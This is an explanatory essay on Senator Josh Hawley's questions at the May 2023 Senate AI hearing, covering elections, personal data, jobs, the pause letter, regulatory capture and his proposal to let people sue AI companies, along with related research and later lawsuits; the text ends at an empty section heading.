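# Josh Hawley at the May 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman and Gary Marcus

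## The hearing and Hawley's opening statement

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on what rules Congress should make for artificial intelligence. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, well known for challenging claims about contemporary AI. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, made an opening statement and questioned the witnesses twice. He asked about elections, personal data, jobs and a pause in AI development, and near the end he proposed letting people sue AI companies.

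ChatGPT was about six months old at the time of the hearing. The week before, *OpenAI CEO Will Testify Before Senate Panel on AI Regulation* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) had announced the session as Altman's first testimony to Congress, and Fortune (2025) later wrote that it "propelled him onto the global stage". In a statement issued for the hearing, Hawley said he expected AI to have "implications for Americans' elections, jobs, and security" and called the hearing "a critical first step towards understanding what Congress should do" (Fortune, 2023). That was a modest aim for a hearing with "rules" in its title, and he kept to it in his opening statement.

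### The chair and the ranking member

The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. According to Richard Blumenthal's office, the subcommittee covers the law on technology and social media platforms, including online privacy and the effects of new technologies. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023, so Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the chair and Hawley was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party.

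A ranking member is the minority party's lead spokesperson on a committee and negotiates with the chair on the party's behalf, according to USAFacts' *Ranking member definition* (2026). The post gave Hawley some leverage, but he could not convene or run a hearing by himself. Under the Judiciary Committee's rules for that Congress, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Committee on the Judiciary Rules of Procedure*, the chair could call a meeting alone on three days' notice, or without that notice if the ranking member consented. Most Senate committees also call for the ranking member's agreement before the chair issues a subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*.

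The press release from Josh Hawley's office is headlined *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), but its first sentence calls him ranking member. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Blumenthal presided. He opened the hearing at 10 a.m., called on each senator in turn and closed it at 12:54 p.m. The headline had some basis, though. Blumenthal thanked Hawley as "my partner in this effort" and said the two of them had agreed to hold more hearings, and Blumenthal's office later described this hearing as one they both held.

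Thirteen senators took part, nine Democrats and four Republicans, according to a list the law firm Akin Gump (2023) compiled the same day. Four of them were not on the subcommittee: Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee; Lindsey Graham, its ranking member; and the Democrats Cory Booker and Peter Welch. The list does not include two Republican subcommittee members, Mike Lee and John Cornyn. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee now chairs the subcommittee, and Hawley chairs the subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, according to the current roster in POPVOX's *Senate Standing committee*.

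### What the senators were talking about

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that can produce and analyse language because engineers trained it to predict the next word in large amounts of text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each prediction to make the right word more likely. To answer a question, the model generates a reply one likely word at a time. This process does not guarantee a true reply, which is why ChatGPT can produce the "hallucinations" that several senators complained about.

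Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like him reading his opening remarks. Voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He then asked what would have happened if the same tools had produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender.

Section 230, which came up repeatedly, is the 1996 US provision that shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. Graham compared it to letting a slander victim sue the slanderer but not the company whose billboard carried the slander. He thought this protection had grown far too strong, and described a mother who reports three times that an app's users are bullying her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. Marcus pointed out that the billboard comparison doesn't fit AI chatbots,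 because they generate their own text, whereas social networks reproduce what their users write.

A private right of action is a legal right for private persons to sue over a violation or harm without waiting for a government agency to act. If Congress bans a practice but leaves enforcement entirely to officials, a person hurt by the practice can complain to the agency but cannot sue under that law. Hawley's phrase, "Federal right of action", means a private right of action that Congress creates by statute.

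### Where the witnesses started

Altman suggested that the government combine licensing and testing for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". Under licensing, a company would need government permission to build or release such a model, and the government could later withdraw that permission.

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench. A wrench can assemble a desk or an airplane, but the rules for each product depend on what it is for.

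Marcus asked for independent scientists to examine AI systems, in something like a clinical trial, before companies release them widely. When Durbin asked which existing agency could handle the dangers, Marcus answered that the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organisation.

The witnesses all wanted some form of regulation but disagreed about what the government should control and at what stage. In their opening remarks, none of them asked for a new right to sue. When Altman next testified before Congress, in May 2025, he joined other technology executives in urging a hands-off approach, which Tech Policy Press called a notable shift from his stance at the 2023 hearing.

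### Hawley's opening statement

Hawley spoke directly after Blumenthal. He said the Senate could not have held this hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". He added that a psychiatry researcher had told him the evening before that large language models were like the invention of the internet "in scale, at least", and potentially far more significant.

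The comparison is weak evidence because Hawley did not name the researcher, and psychiatry is not closely related to computer science. It is also only about size. The internet let almost anyone publish, but it also gave a few companies great influence over what everyone else reads. Someone could therefore fully accept the comparison and still not know who stands to gain power from AI.

Hawley then asked what kind of innovation AI would be, and newspapers picked up his comparison. He said it might turn out like the printing press, which "diffused knowledge and power and learning widely" and led "above all, to greater liberty", or like the atom bomb, a "huge technological breakthrough" with terrible consequences that "continue to haunt us to this day".

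The two halves of Hawley's comparison don't quite match. He said the printing press gave ordinary people knowledge and power they had not had before, but he spoke only of how bad the atomic bomb's results were. He did not say that the bomb gave power to a few, although only a few governments have ever owned nuclear weapons. When he spoke of "the power of the few" a little later, he was talking about AI.

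His account of the press is also rosy. English governments licensed printing until 1695, more than two centuries after William Caxton set up the country's first press, so whether printing spread power depended heavily on the law as well as the machine. That history would have supported Hawley's next point, that the outcome for AI was still open. He said nobody in the room knew which way it would go, because the answer "has not yet been written", and writing it was partly the job of the senators and of the American people. He wanted the technology to be used for "the liberty of the American people, not for the power of the few".

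This is the clearest remark about power in the statement, and it treats who gains from an invention as a political question that people decide. Hawley did not say who "the few" are. If he meant technology companies, the natural remedies are lawsuits or antitrust law, but if he meant the government, a new federal agency with power over AI might make matters worse. He did not settle this in his questions later that morning, when he worried about Google and Meta but also about governments, political campaigns and foreign actors.

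Hawley next cited the Swiss psychologist Carl Jung. He said Jung had warned early in the twentieth century that humanity's capacity for technological revolution had "far outpaced our ethical and moral ability" to handle what it made, and that the rest of the century "largely bore him out". Hawley was paraphrasing and didn't name a book, lecture or year, so there is no specific text to check his account against.

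The appeal to Jung is also hard to reconcile with the example of the printing press. If people's morals lag behind their tools, ordinary users would be as unready for a powerful tool as the few, so giving it to everybody is little comfort. Hawley did not address this. He then mentioned the AI that other countries, including China, were developing, which introduced another contest for power, between the United States and its adversaries. He ended by asking whether Americans would balance innovation against their "ethical and moral responsibility to humanity, to liberty", and to the freedom of the country.

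Other speakers took Hawley's comparisons of AI to the printing press and the atomic bomb further than he did. A few minutes later, Altman took up the hopeful one, saying that AI "can be a printing press moment" if everyone worked to make it so. Blumenthal treated the atomic age as a precedent for international cooperation. Graham moved from the bomb to nuclear power and then to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, and got Altman to agree that AI also needed a licence and an agency. Hawley drew no such conclusion from his comparison, and by the end of the hearing he was openly doubtful about agencies.

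Hawley's opening statement proposed no laws. Blumenthal, speaking just before him, had proposed several. Blumenthal wanted Congress to require AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and he was ready to restrict or ban the most dangerous uses. He also said, "When AI companies and their clients cause harm, they should be held liable," and called Section 230 a mistake that Congress should not repeat. Blumenthal had therefore already stated the principle behind Hawley's later proposal for lawsuits, but he had not said who should be able to sue or under what law. Hawley went on to address those questions.

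### The order of questioning

Blumenthal allowed each senator seven minutes for questions and answers. He went first and Hawley second, followed by Durbin, Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Graham, Chris Coons, John Kennedy, Mazie Hirono, Alex Padilla, Jon Ossoff, Booker and Welch. Hawley used his time to ask whether models that can predict public opinion are a danger to elections, and how an AI system trained on personal data could capture people's attention.

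Hawley asked the rest of his questions in a second round, where the only other questioners were Blumenthal and Booker. Blackburn had said she was keeping "a host of questions" on data security and privacy for a second round, but she did not speak in it. Hawley read out a list of harms, starting with lost jobs, and asked about the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. He then turned to lawsuits. Akin Gump's summary covers only the first round, senator by senator, so it includes Hawley's worries about elections and advertising but omits his one legislative proposal.

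After the hearing, Durbin, Blumenthal and Kennedy sent the witnesses written questions, as did Thom Tillis, a Republican on the full committee who had not attended. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists none from Hawley.

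## His questions about elections, personal data and jobs

Hawley told the witnesses that he was trying "to get my head around" what large language models could do. He started with elections. He argued that language models can predict public opinion, that companies, governments, campaigns or foreign actors can use those predictions to "fine-tune strategies", and that the resulting messages will change how people vote. He had brought a research paper to support the first claim, but for the last he relied on his memory of earlier testimony about Google Search.

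### Can a language model predict public opinion?

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues tested whether a model trained on a news outlet's coverage would give the same answers as the outlet's audience. Hawley described it as work from MIT and Google, but the researchers were at MIT and Harvard, and Eric Chu joined Google only later.

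The researchers used BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that is far smaller than the one behind ChatGPT. BERT learns by filling in words removed from sentences. The researchers made separate models for CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and NPR by training BERT further on one week of each outlet's coronavirus articles. They then compared each model's output with survey answers that the outlet's audience gave the Pew Research Center about a week later, in the spring of 2020.

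To put a survey question to BERT, the researchers rewrote it as a sentence with a gap. One sentence said that closing most businesses was "blank" to deal with the outbreak, and the candidate words were "necessary" and "unnecessary". Before it was trained on any of the news, BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188. The researchers divided the news-trained model's probability by that figure to get a score. If a week of coverage had raised the probability to 0.282, the score would have been 1.5. They also counted synonyms such as "required", so that the score would depend less on the exact wording. They then fitted a statistical model to turn scores into predicted shares of the audience.

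The scores had a correlation of 0.458 with the real answers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. BERT without the news had a correlation of 0.274, so the coverage improved the predictions somewhat. But the scores alone accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the answers. Hawley said the model could predict opinions "with remarkable accuracy", which is too strong for these results, although Chu and colleagues had themselves written of "surprising fidelity". The model predicted what share of a group would choose an answer rather than what any individual thought, and none of the tests involved candidates or votes.

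The results were weaker for consumer confidence, which the researchers tested using 24 months of surveys from the University of Michigan. Across all the questions, the correlation was only 0.104. It reached 0.376 for questions about how the wider economy had changed, but it was negative for questions about how people's own circumstances had changed. This is to be expected, since the news covers the national economy and not a particular reader's pay or pension. It is also a serious limitation for a campaign that wants to know whether voters feel poorer.

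Chu and colleagues said that they had not measured whether news coverage causes opinions, and that their models could not replace surveys. They thought more powerful models might do better, and Hawley has a point here, because BERT was already old in 2023. A good model would also be cheap to run every day, whereas a national survey can cost $10 to $1,000 per interview.

Campaigns have had polls for decades, so they could already learn what groups of people think. Hawley's argument depends on a model being able to predict how people will react to a message they have not yet seen. The paper mentions studying the effects of particular phrasing as a possible future use, but the researchers did not test this.

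### The Google Search testimony

Hawley then recalled that the committee had heard testimony, "I think 3 years ago", about the effect of Google Search on undecided voters. He didn't name the witness, but he probably meant the psychologist Robert Epstein, who testified on 16 July 2019 at *Google and Censorship through Search Engines*, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing chaired by Ted Cruz.

In experiments published in 2015, Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed undecided voters search results ranked to favour one candidate, and found that this could shift voting preferences by 20% or more. Epstein also studied real Google results from 2016 and claimed that they had favoured Hillary Clinton. According to the Daily Herald, he concluded that bias in the results could have shifted between 2.6 million and 10.4 million votes.

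The dispute is mostly about the 2016 estimate. After Donald Trump publicised the claim, PolitiFact reported that Epstein's team had recorded the searches of 95 people, only 21 of whom called themselves undecided. Experts told the fact-checkers that the study had major flaws and unexplained assumptions. Epstein objected to Trump's version, saying he had never claimed that Google deliberately manipulated the election. Google denied ever re-ranking results to influence political opinion.

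The 2015 experiments are decent evidence that search rankings can influence people when someone manipulates them. Estimating an effect on millions of votes also requires knowing how biased the real results were and whether real voters, who also see advertisements, follow the news and talk to friends, react as the experimental subjects did. A sample of 95 people is not enough to determine this. Hawley nonetheless treated the "enormous effect" of search rankings as established and said, without giving evidence, that language models were "orders of magnitude" more powerful.

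### From prediction to persuasion

Altman agreed that Hawley should worry, but said he was most concerned about "the more general ability of these models to manipulate, to persuade", including through one-on-one "interactive disinformation". He suggested that companies should have to tell people when they are talking to an AI. He also expected the public to adapt, as it had learned to distrust Photoshopped images, though he thought AI would be like Photoshop "on steroids". Later that morning he told Jon Ossoff that the ability to influence a person's beliefs or behaviour would be a good threshold for requiring a licence.

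Marcus thought the risk was "actually worse" than the one Hawley had described, because chatbots might manipulate people directly, perhaps without anyone intending it. He cited research by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with the help of a slanted AI assistant shifted towards its opinion. Marcus saw the underlying problem as outsiders not knowing what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, so they could not tell which views it might favour.

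This improved on Hawley's argument because a chatbot that can persuade people in conversation can ask them what they think, so it does not need a forecast of public opinion first.

Researchers have since tested whether knowing more about a person makes an AI more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, with 76,977 participants in Britain. Each participant rated a political opinion, talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. Some of the models had personal information about the participant, such as their starting view and reasons, or their age, gender and party. This made the models more persuasive by an average of only 0.43 percentage points, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and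 evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

Other findings on personalisation are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews several, including one in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations did better than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both experiments, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. A campaign can therefore do worse with bad predictions than with none, and BERT's predictions were often bad.

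One part of the 2025 study comes close to what Hawley feared. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of freely available models, but only about 0.63 points to that of commercial ones. The method also made a small model, of a size that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Predicting how people will respond to an argument can therefore help someone tune a message, but it doesn't require knowing much about them.

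### Would the messages move voters?

There is now strong evidence that an AI can change people's minds in a direct conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation lasting about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved it a further 4.6 points.

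Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which gives some support to Altman's worry about disinformation.

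The same researchers tested whether the AI could affect behaviour as well as opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from changing a vote, however. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a campaign would benefit most from conversations shortly before election day.

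The difficulty is getting people to have the conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

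Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden arguments would have moved support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

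One reason is that 40% of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But lack of exposure cannot fully explain this, because people whose ordinary conversations offered more openings encountered the arguments more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is much weaker than a long argument. Users also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

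It is hard to say how far this applies to an election. The researchers chose basic income because most Americans have no firm view of it, so a contest between well-known candidates should be harder to influence. But they also deliberately restrained the chatbot, and a less cautious company might push harder, at greater risk of discovery. Velez and colleagues note that even a very small effect could matter in a close race.

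Most of the actors on Hawley's list do not control a popular chatbot. A campaign or a foreign government would have to contact voters itself, perhaps by text message, and keep them talking. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations already reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations. This seems a more realistic threat to elections than the one Hawley asked about, and it depends much less on forecasting public opinion. Hawley did not pursue Altman's suggestion about disclosure, but in the second round he returned to election misinformation as one of the harms people might sue over.

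### Personal data and the "war for attention"

Hawley next asked about the personal data that companies such as Google and Meta collect. He imagined an AI that is trained on this data, "knows each of us better than ourselves" and can work out what will hold each person's attention. He said social media platforms already make money by competing for clicks, and AI could end up "supercharging that war for attention". He asked whether to worry about the commercial uses and the manipulation that might follow.

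Holding people's attention is a separate issue from political persuasion, although Hawley combined the two when he spoke of grabbing people's attention and then eliciting responses from them. An app can keep someone watching videos for hours without changing their opinions. The small benefit from personalisation in the political experiments is therefore weak evidence about whether personal data can make an app harder to stop using.

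Altman said that people should be concerned, but mainly about other companies. "We don't have an ad-based business model," he said, so OpenAI was not building profiles of its users or trying to get them to use ChatGPT more. He said it would prefer that they used it less, because it was short of GPUs, the chips that run its models. He thought other companies were already using AI to predict which advertisements people would like. Marcus agreed that highly targeted advertising was "definitely going to come", and added that OpenAI was now working with Microsoft, whose plans he did not know. Montgomery said that IBM sold to businesses rather than consumers, and recommended that companies disclose what data they train on.

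Hawley did not follow up, although he had asked about training on personal data and Altman had replied mostly about advertising. When Blumenthal later asked what OpenAI did to protect privacy, Altman said the company did not train on data that business customers sent through its API, but that ChatGPT users "can opt out of us training on your data".

Cory Booker got a more revealing answer about advertising than Hawley had. He asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads, and Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never," but said he liked charging for subscriptions. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and the test began in February with US adults on the free version or the cheapest subscription. OpenAI chose the ads partly by the topic of the conversation and, for users who allowed it, by their past chats. The company said that ads would not affect ChatGPT's answers, that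 advertisers would not see people's conversations, and that it did not design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it.

Altman's answer to Hawley was accurate in 2023, but it described a business decision that OpenAI was free to change and did change in less than three years. OpenAI's promises about answers and privacy limit what Hawley feared, but they are the company's own promises, and it now has a financial reason to want more of its users' attention, which Altman had told Hawley it did not have.

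### Jobs and the IBM figure

Hawley put job losses first in his second-round list of harms and said this one "isn't speculative". He told Montgomery that IBM had announced it was "potentially laying off 7,800 people", a third of its "non-consumer-facing workforce", because of AI. He did not ask her about the layoffs or ask anyone a separate question about jobs, and Montgomery never responded to the figure.

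Two weeks before the hearing, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or suspend hiring for back-office jobs, in areas such as human resources. About 26,000 people at IBM worked in roles that did not deal with customers, and Krishna said he could see AI and automation replacing 30% of those roles over five years. The figure of 7,800 is 30% of 26,000, and IBM had not announced that many layoffs. It said that part of any reduction would come from not refilling jobs when people left.

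Hawley's claim is less wrong because he said "potentially", and 30% is close enough to a third. But a role can be replaced without dismissing the person in it, particularly over five years in which many people would leave anyway. Krishna was also giving a forecast, so the example was more speculative than Hawley suggested.

IBM's later staffing changes don't look like a mass layoff caused by AI. In May 2025 Krishna told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees, but that IBM's total employment had risen because it was hiring more programmers and salespeople. In late 2025 the company cut a "low single-digit" percentage of its workforce of about 270,000, but it presented this as a shift in its business and did not blame AI. In February 2026 it said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Krishna's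 five-year forecast runs until 2028, so it could still come true.

Blumenthal had handled job losses better in the first round, when he called them his "biggest nightmare" and asked all three witnesses about them. Altman said GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", but would entirely automate some jobs, and that better ones would follow. Montgomery expected AI to change every job and talked about IBM's plan to train 30 million people by 2030. Marcus doubted that new jobs would always replace the old ones, as they had in the past, but said nobody knew whether the change would take ten years or a hundred.

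The evidence so far does not settle the disagreement between Altman and Marcus. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford have found that employment among workers in their early twenties has lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists have not found large job losses across the whole workforce.

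## His case for letting people sue AI companies

After reading out his list of harms, Hawley asked the witnesses what could be done about them. He brought up a pause in AI development, explained why he distrusted the idea of a new agency, and then offered his own proposal, letting people sue AI companies. The exchange takes up only a few pages of the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

### The six-month pause

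Hawley said that about 1,000 technology and AI leaders, "everybody from Andrew Yang to Elon Musk", had called for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed their letter, told him this was "not quite correct". He said about 27,000 people had signed it, and they wanted to halt only systems like GPT-5. Marcus was right about the scope, because the signatories stated that they did not want to pause AI development in general.

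Hawley asked Marcus three times whether he personally supported the moratorium. Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He mainly wanted to stop companies from releasing a system to around 100 million people before outsiders had reviewed it.

Altman said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. It was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, so by his account a six-month pause would have had little effect on OpenAI. He still opposed it because he didn't know what anyone would do when it ended. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model has to pass. Montgomery thought companies should prioritize ethics and responsible technology instead of pausing.

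Hawley asked Montgomery whether a pause wouldn't help people develop those safety standards. This was a good question and close to the letter's reasoning, since the signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. It also partly answers Altman, but it leaves open who would make every laboratory stop. Montgomery said she was not sure a pause was practical, and Hawley moved on without saying he supported one. Blumenthal then warned that America's adversaries would not wait, and Booker pointed out that nobody could enforce a pause. Marcus agreed with Booker and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems.

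### Why he doubted a new agency

By this point Altman, Marcus and several senators had backed a new agency. Hawley said "maybe that would work", but that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the pattern in American history for 100 years. Economists call this regulatory capture. A company has a lot at stake in its regulator's decisions, while most people have too little at stake to pay attention. Regulators also depend on the industry for information and sometimes for their next job, so an agency can gradually come to serve the industry it should be controlling.

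Peter Welch, who wanted a commission for AI, had unintentionally given an example of regulatory capture. He pointed to the one Congress created when railroads were "running rampant" over farmers. This was the Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887, which economists often describe as captured because it came to protect railroads and trucking companies from competition. Congress abolished it in 1995.

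Marcus had also warned Welch about a more specific form of regulatory capture, in which rules are so burdensome that only big companies can comply. The agency then appears strict while keeping out small competitors. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general and federal prosecutor, worried more about resources. He said that even ten new agencies would be no match for the companies without enough money and scientific expertise.

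An underfunded agency needs more money, and a captured one may need stricter rules about who can work there. Neither problem shows that Congress should do without an agency, and Hawley's only evidence was one sentence of history. But the risk of capture is a good reason not to rely on an agency alone, especially when the head of a leading company is asking for one.

### The proposal and the objections

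"Why don't we just let people sue you?" Hawley asked. He wanted Congress to give anyone harmed by generative AI the right to sue under federal law, including through class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many with the same complaint. His examples of harm were medical and election misinformation.

Hawley argued that industries capture the agencies that regulate them, that Congress can let people sue AI companies instead, and that the threat of huge damages would make those companies more careful. He called letting people sue "crowdsourcing". A company can cultivate the same regulators for years, but it can't choose who sues it. He was right that Congress can pass such a law, as it has for job discrimination and inaccurate credit reports. But companies can lobby Congress as it writes the law, just as they can lobby an agency.

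Altman responded by asking, "Can't people sue us?" Graham had asked him almost the same thing in the first round: "if I'm harmed by it, can I sue you?" Altman had replied that this was beyond his legal expertise, and that the suits OpenAI had faced were mostly "pretty frivolous". Graham thought the law should treat AI like a ladder. People can sue the maker of a bad one, but there are also standards for making them. He therefore wanted both lawsuits and a licensing agency, whereas Hawley presented lawsuits as an alternative to an agency.

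Hawley told Altman that there was no federal right of action that would "guarantee you the ability to get into court". Congress had indeed passed no such law for generative AI. But Altman was right that people could already sue, because Americans bring most claims over dangerous products and careless conduct under state law and don't need permission from Congress. At a hearing Hawley chaired in September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified that state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, could already hold AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ohm still wanted Congress to add strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful.

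Marcus thought existing law left gaps. He said it was unclear about copyright, and that courts had no way to deal with billions of pieces of misinformation rather than a single false statement. He expected Hawley's plan to "make a lot of lawyers wealthy" and to work too slowly, because a case can take ten years or more. Hawley asked whether it would really be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. Hawley then argued that the threat of a suit is powerful by itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion, well over its annual revenue. Marcus replied that he was "in no way asking to take litigation off the table".

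Hawley's reply about the threat is good, because a company that expects to lose a lawsuit in five years may change its product now. It is weaker for a new company with little money, or for one that expects to be rich enough by then to pay. No one mentioned that OpenAI's terms of use in 2023 required most American users to take disputes to a private arbitrator and to give up class actions. The Supreme Court generally enforces such terms, so Congress would also have to override them to "open the courthouse doors", as Hawley put it.

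Blumenthal then told Montgomery that the duty of care she had suggested "fits the idea of a private right of action". A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and a private right of action would let people sue companies that failed to meet their obligations. Hawley had described only the right to sue, so it was unclear whether plaintiffs would have to prove that a company had been careless or only that it had harmed them.

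Montgomery agreed with Blumenthal and added that "AI is not a shield". She said a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible even if it relied on an AI tool. In both examples, the responsible company is the one using the tool, and for IBM's tools that would often be IBM's customer.

### Does Section 230 protect chatbots?

Hawley told Altman, "you're not protected by Section 230." A minute or two later, Marcus said nobody knew whether Section 230 applied to generative AI, and Hawley answered that it would be "easy" for Congress to pass a law saying it didn't. Congress would not need to do so if Hawley's first statement were settled law.

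The first statement was a reasonable prediction. A company loses Section 230 protection if it helped create the content, and chatbots, as Marcus had told Graham, generate their own text. But a company could argue that the real sources are the user's prompt and the websites a chatbot draws on, especially when the chatbot is only summarising a web page. No court had decided the question by May 2023. A law settling it in advance would be worth passing because it could save plaintiffs years of argument.

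In June 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to let people sue AI companies. That December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans’ Right to Protect Themselves* (2024) says the bill would end a deal that "currently shields" AI companies. This contradicts what Hawley told Altman eight months earlier, and both claims are stated too confidently.

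Altman had told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230 protection. But in November 2025, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences in response to a lawsuit by the parents of a dead teenager. Hawley's wish to settle the question by statute therefore looks more justified now than it did at the hearing. Even without immunity, though, a plaintiff would still need to show that the company had broken some law.

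### A voter sent to the wrong address

Amy Klobuchar had described a test in which her staff asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and where voters should go instead. It made up an address, "1234 Elm Street". A voter who asked a chatbot where to vote, went to an address like this, and found the right place only after it had closed might sue the AI company.

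She has suffered a real harm that existing law handles badly. Negligence law mainly compensates people for bodily injury and property damage, and for careless information it usually covers money lost in business dealings. A lost vote is none of these. In the month of the hearing, Minnesota passed a law that lets people sue over false voting information, but only if the sender knew it was false and meant to stop someone from voting. Nobody at the AI company would have known about this answer or intended it.

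She would also have to prove that she would have voted if the chatbot had given her the right address. A saved conversation would help. The company would point to its warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes, and to the official website where she could have checked. Similar warnings helped OpenAI in 2025, when a Georgia court rejected a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement, but the journalist did not believe it. The voter's case would be stronger in that respect because she believed the chatbot.

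To sue in federal court, she would also need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A voter who missed the election could probably show this, but someone who received the same false address and already knew where to vote could not.

Congress could help her a great deal by passing a statute that makes companies liable for a lost vote, sets a fixed sum so that she need not put a price on it, and removes any need to prove intent. The statute could also make the company pay her legal costs if she won, since few lawyers would otherwise take such a small claim.

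But Congress cannot give standing to people who were not harmed. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), 8,185 people sued a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged them as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for the false flags, because the bureau had sent only their reports to outside businesses. A class action over a chatbot's false information about polling places would run into the same problem. The voters would also have had separate conversations with the chatbot and relied on them to different degrees, which would make it harder to try their claims together. No statute could restore the voter's lost vote, since a court would reach a verdict long after the election. Marcus's objection that lawsuits are slow is therefore strongest here, and testing chatbots before an election would do more good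 than suing afterward.

Harmful medical advice fits existing law much better, because a patient can show a physical injury and the cost of treating it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit over a woman's death. Her parents allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked lung artery). These plaintiffs still have to prove that the advice caused the injury, which is difficult when someone was already ill. But both suits are in California state court, and neither needed a federal right of action. Hawley mentioned medical and election misinformation together, but his proposal would make much more difference to suits over election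 misinformation.

### What happened when people sued

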